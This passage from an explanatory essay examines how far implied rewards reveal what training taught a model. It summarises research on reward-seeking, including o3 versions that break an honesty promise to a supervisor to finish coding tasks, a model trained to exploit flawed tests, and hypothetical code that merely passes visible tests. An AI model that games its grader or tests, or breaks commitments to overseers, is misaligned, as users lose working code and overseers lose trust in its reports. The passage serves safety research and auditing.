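When Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for text close to the line, measured by the number of edits needed to turn the text into the line, models could learn the line even from a negligible starting probability. The log ratios would then partly reflect the partial credit. An auditor might find that near misses had a high implied reward and correctly conclude that the developers rewarded them, without realizing that the developers did so only to teach the exact line.

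### Several stages in one ratio

Most assistants go through both SFT and reinforcement learning, so comparing the final model with the pretrained model combines the effects of imitation and reward. Suppose SFT changes the probabilities of two answers from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 each. Reinforcement learning with $\beta = 1$ then gives the first answer a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0, which changes their probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27.

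| Comparison | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained to SFT | −0.59 | +1.61 |
| SFT to final | +0.38 | −0.62 |
| Pretrained to final | −0.21 | +0.99 |

The overall implied reward favors the second answer, even though the only reward used in training favored the first. An auditor with the SFT model could separate the stages, because log ratios add across stages. But companies often release only the pretrained and final models, or only the final one.

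Most of the difference between a pretrained model and an assistant may well come from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), not reinforcement learning. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with either 2 or 32 passes through the SFT data, then applied reinforcement learning. The weights moved much less during reinforcement learning than during SFT. Weight changes are only a rough guide to changes in probability, since a small change to an important weight can matter more than a large change elsewhere. Even so, the result is a reason for caution in treating the difference between the two models as the reward used in reinforcement learning.

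### Models without a common ancestor

There is no training reward to recover from the difference between Gemma and Llama, because nobody trained one to become the other. The implied reward from Gemma to Llama and its negative, from Llama to Gemma, describe the difference equally well. If two models had perfectly learned separate collections of text, their log ratio would be $\log(p_{\text{data 2}}/p_{\text{data 1}})$. A sentence twice as common in the second collection would then have an implied reward of +0.69, regardless of whether the developers preferred it.

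Llama's preference for "Freedom" and Gemma's preference for "Love" are still a real difference in behavior, and the experiments on newly trained reward models showed that such differences can persist. To study what the companies rewarded, an auditor would do better to compare each assistant with its own pretrained version, because that comparison at least measures a change that training made.

Scoring whole words with each model's own tokenization allows comparison between models with different vocabularies, but the scores are approximate. A model can usually produce the same text from several token sequences, and the text's exact probability is the sum of the probabilities of all those sequences. One sequence usually accounts for most of that sum.

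### The same reward, different goals

Even a perfectly recovered reward would not establish what the model is trying to do. Suppose one model has learned to write code that helps the user, and another has learned to write whatever is approved by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. On the training prompts, the grader approves only helpful code. Both models have gone from writing helpful code 50% of the time to 90%, so its log ratio is +0.59 in both cases.

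Suppose on a new prompt the grader would prefer code that merely passes the visible tests. The first model still writes helpful code 90% of the time, and the second does 10% of the time. Their log ratios are now +0.59 and −1.61. An auditor who had looked only at the training prompts would have found the same implied reward for both.

More data of the same kind would not help, because both goals lead to the same answers on such data. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the same point about training. A model tries out different reasons for its actions as well as different actions, and the reward constrains the reasons much less.

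Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish these goals in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. To measure it, they fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents with opposite claims. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. If the first copy then prioritizes finishing the task over honesty more than the second does, beliefs about the grader must be influencing the copies more than beliefs about the leadership.

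Telling a model in the prompt what the grader wants would be easier, but the model might not believe it, or might realize it is being tested. In one example, a model chose the user's preference over the grader's because it reasoned that the evaluators would reward that choice.

The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model must either keep a promise of honesty to a supervisor or break it to complete a coding task. The first two columns of results show how often each version broke the promise.

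| Version of o3 | Believes grader rewards completion | Believes grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.21 |

The change in belief roughly doubled the odds of breaking the promise for the early version and multiplied them by about 68 for the late version.

The last column has a direct connection to implied rewards, although Højmark and colleagues don't describe it as one. Let $\pi_C$ be the copy that believes the grader rewards completion and $\pi_H$ the copy that believes it rewards honesty. Adding up the probabilities of all responses that break or keep the promise gives

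$$\log\frac{\pi_C(\text{break})}{\pi_C(\text{keep})} - \log\frac{\pi_H(\text{break})}{\pi_H(\text{keep})} = r_{H\to C}(\text{break}) - r_{H\to C}(\text{keep})$$

where $r_{H\to C}$ is the implied reward, with $\beta = 1$, for turning the second copy into the first. Nobody rewarded either copy for breaking promises, since their only further training was on documents. The implied reward is useful here because the researchers controlled the one difference between the copies, so they knew what it measured.

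The percentages need careful interpretation because both sets of documents made the early version break the promise less often than before, perhaps because they made honesty more salient. The gap between copies is less sensitive to this. The researchers also checked whether o3 was just becoming more responsive to anyone's preferences, using 14 coding tests and harmless choices such as quotation mark style. The tendency to side with the grader generally rose during training, though more on some tests than others. When the documents contrasted two authorities other than the grader, the effect changed comparatively little.

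Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, and a version trained to exploit flawed tests shifted by 86. Comparing the two models' log-probabilities on programming problems could reveal that one had learned to cheat, but finding out how broadly the training had changed its behavior would require testing both models with contrasting beliefs about the grader's preference.

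The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce it but did not find it in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This does not refute the original result, because Olmo 3 and o3 had different training, but it means an auditor can't infer reward-seeking just from knowing that a model went through this kind of training.

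### Why a general goal might spread

Researchers are trying to predict when training will favor one motive over another. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework is meant to give researchers a quantitative way to compare and test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

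*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore the hypothesis that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. In the toy model, the less likely a model is to reason about reward at the start, the more varied the training must be for that reasoning to take over. The boundary between where it takes over and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

The variety of training tasks could affect what a model learns. Suppose training uses 100 kinds of task in equal numbers. A trick that works on one kind is reinforced on 1% of the prompts. A habit of working out what the grader wants could be reinforced on all of them, so it might spread even if it started out much rarer than any of the tricks. In each task, the log ratio would show only that successful answers had become more likely.

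Reward-seeking is also only one of the goals that could produce the same behavior in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking seems plausible because it is simple and requires no unnecessary chain of reasoning, but that other goals share these advantages. The experiment with o3 distinguishes a grader's preferences from those of users and developers. To detect a different goal, an auditor would first have to think of it, and would then need documents that put it in conflict with the grader's approval.
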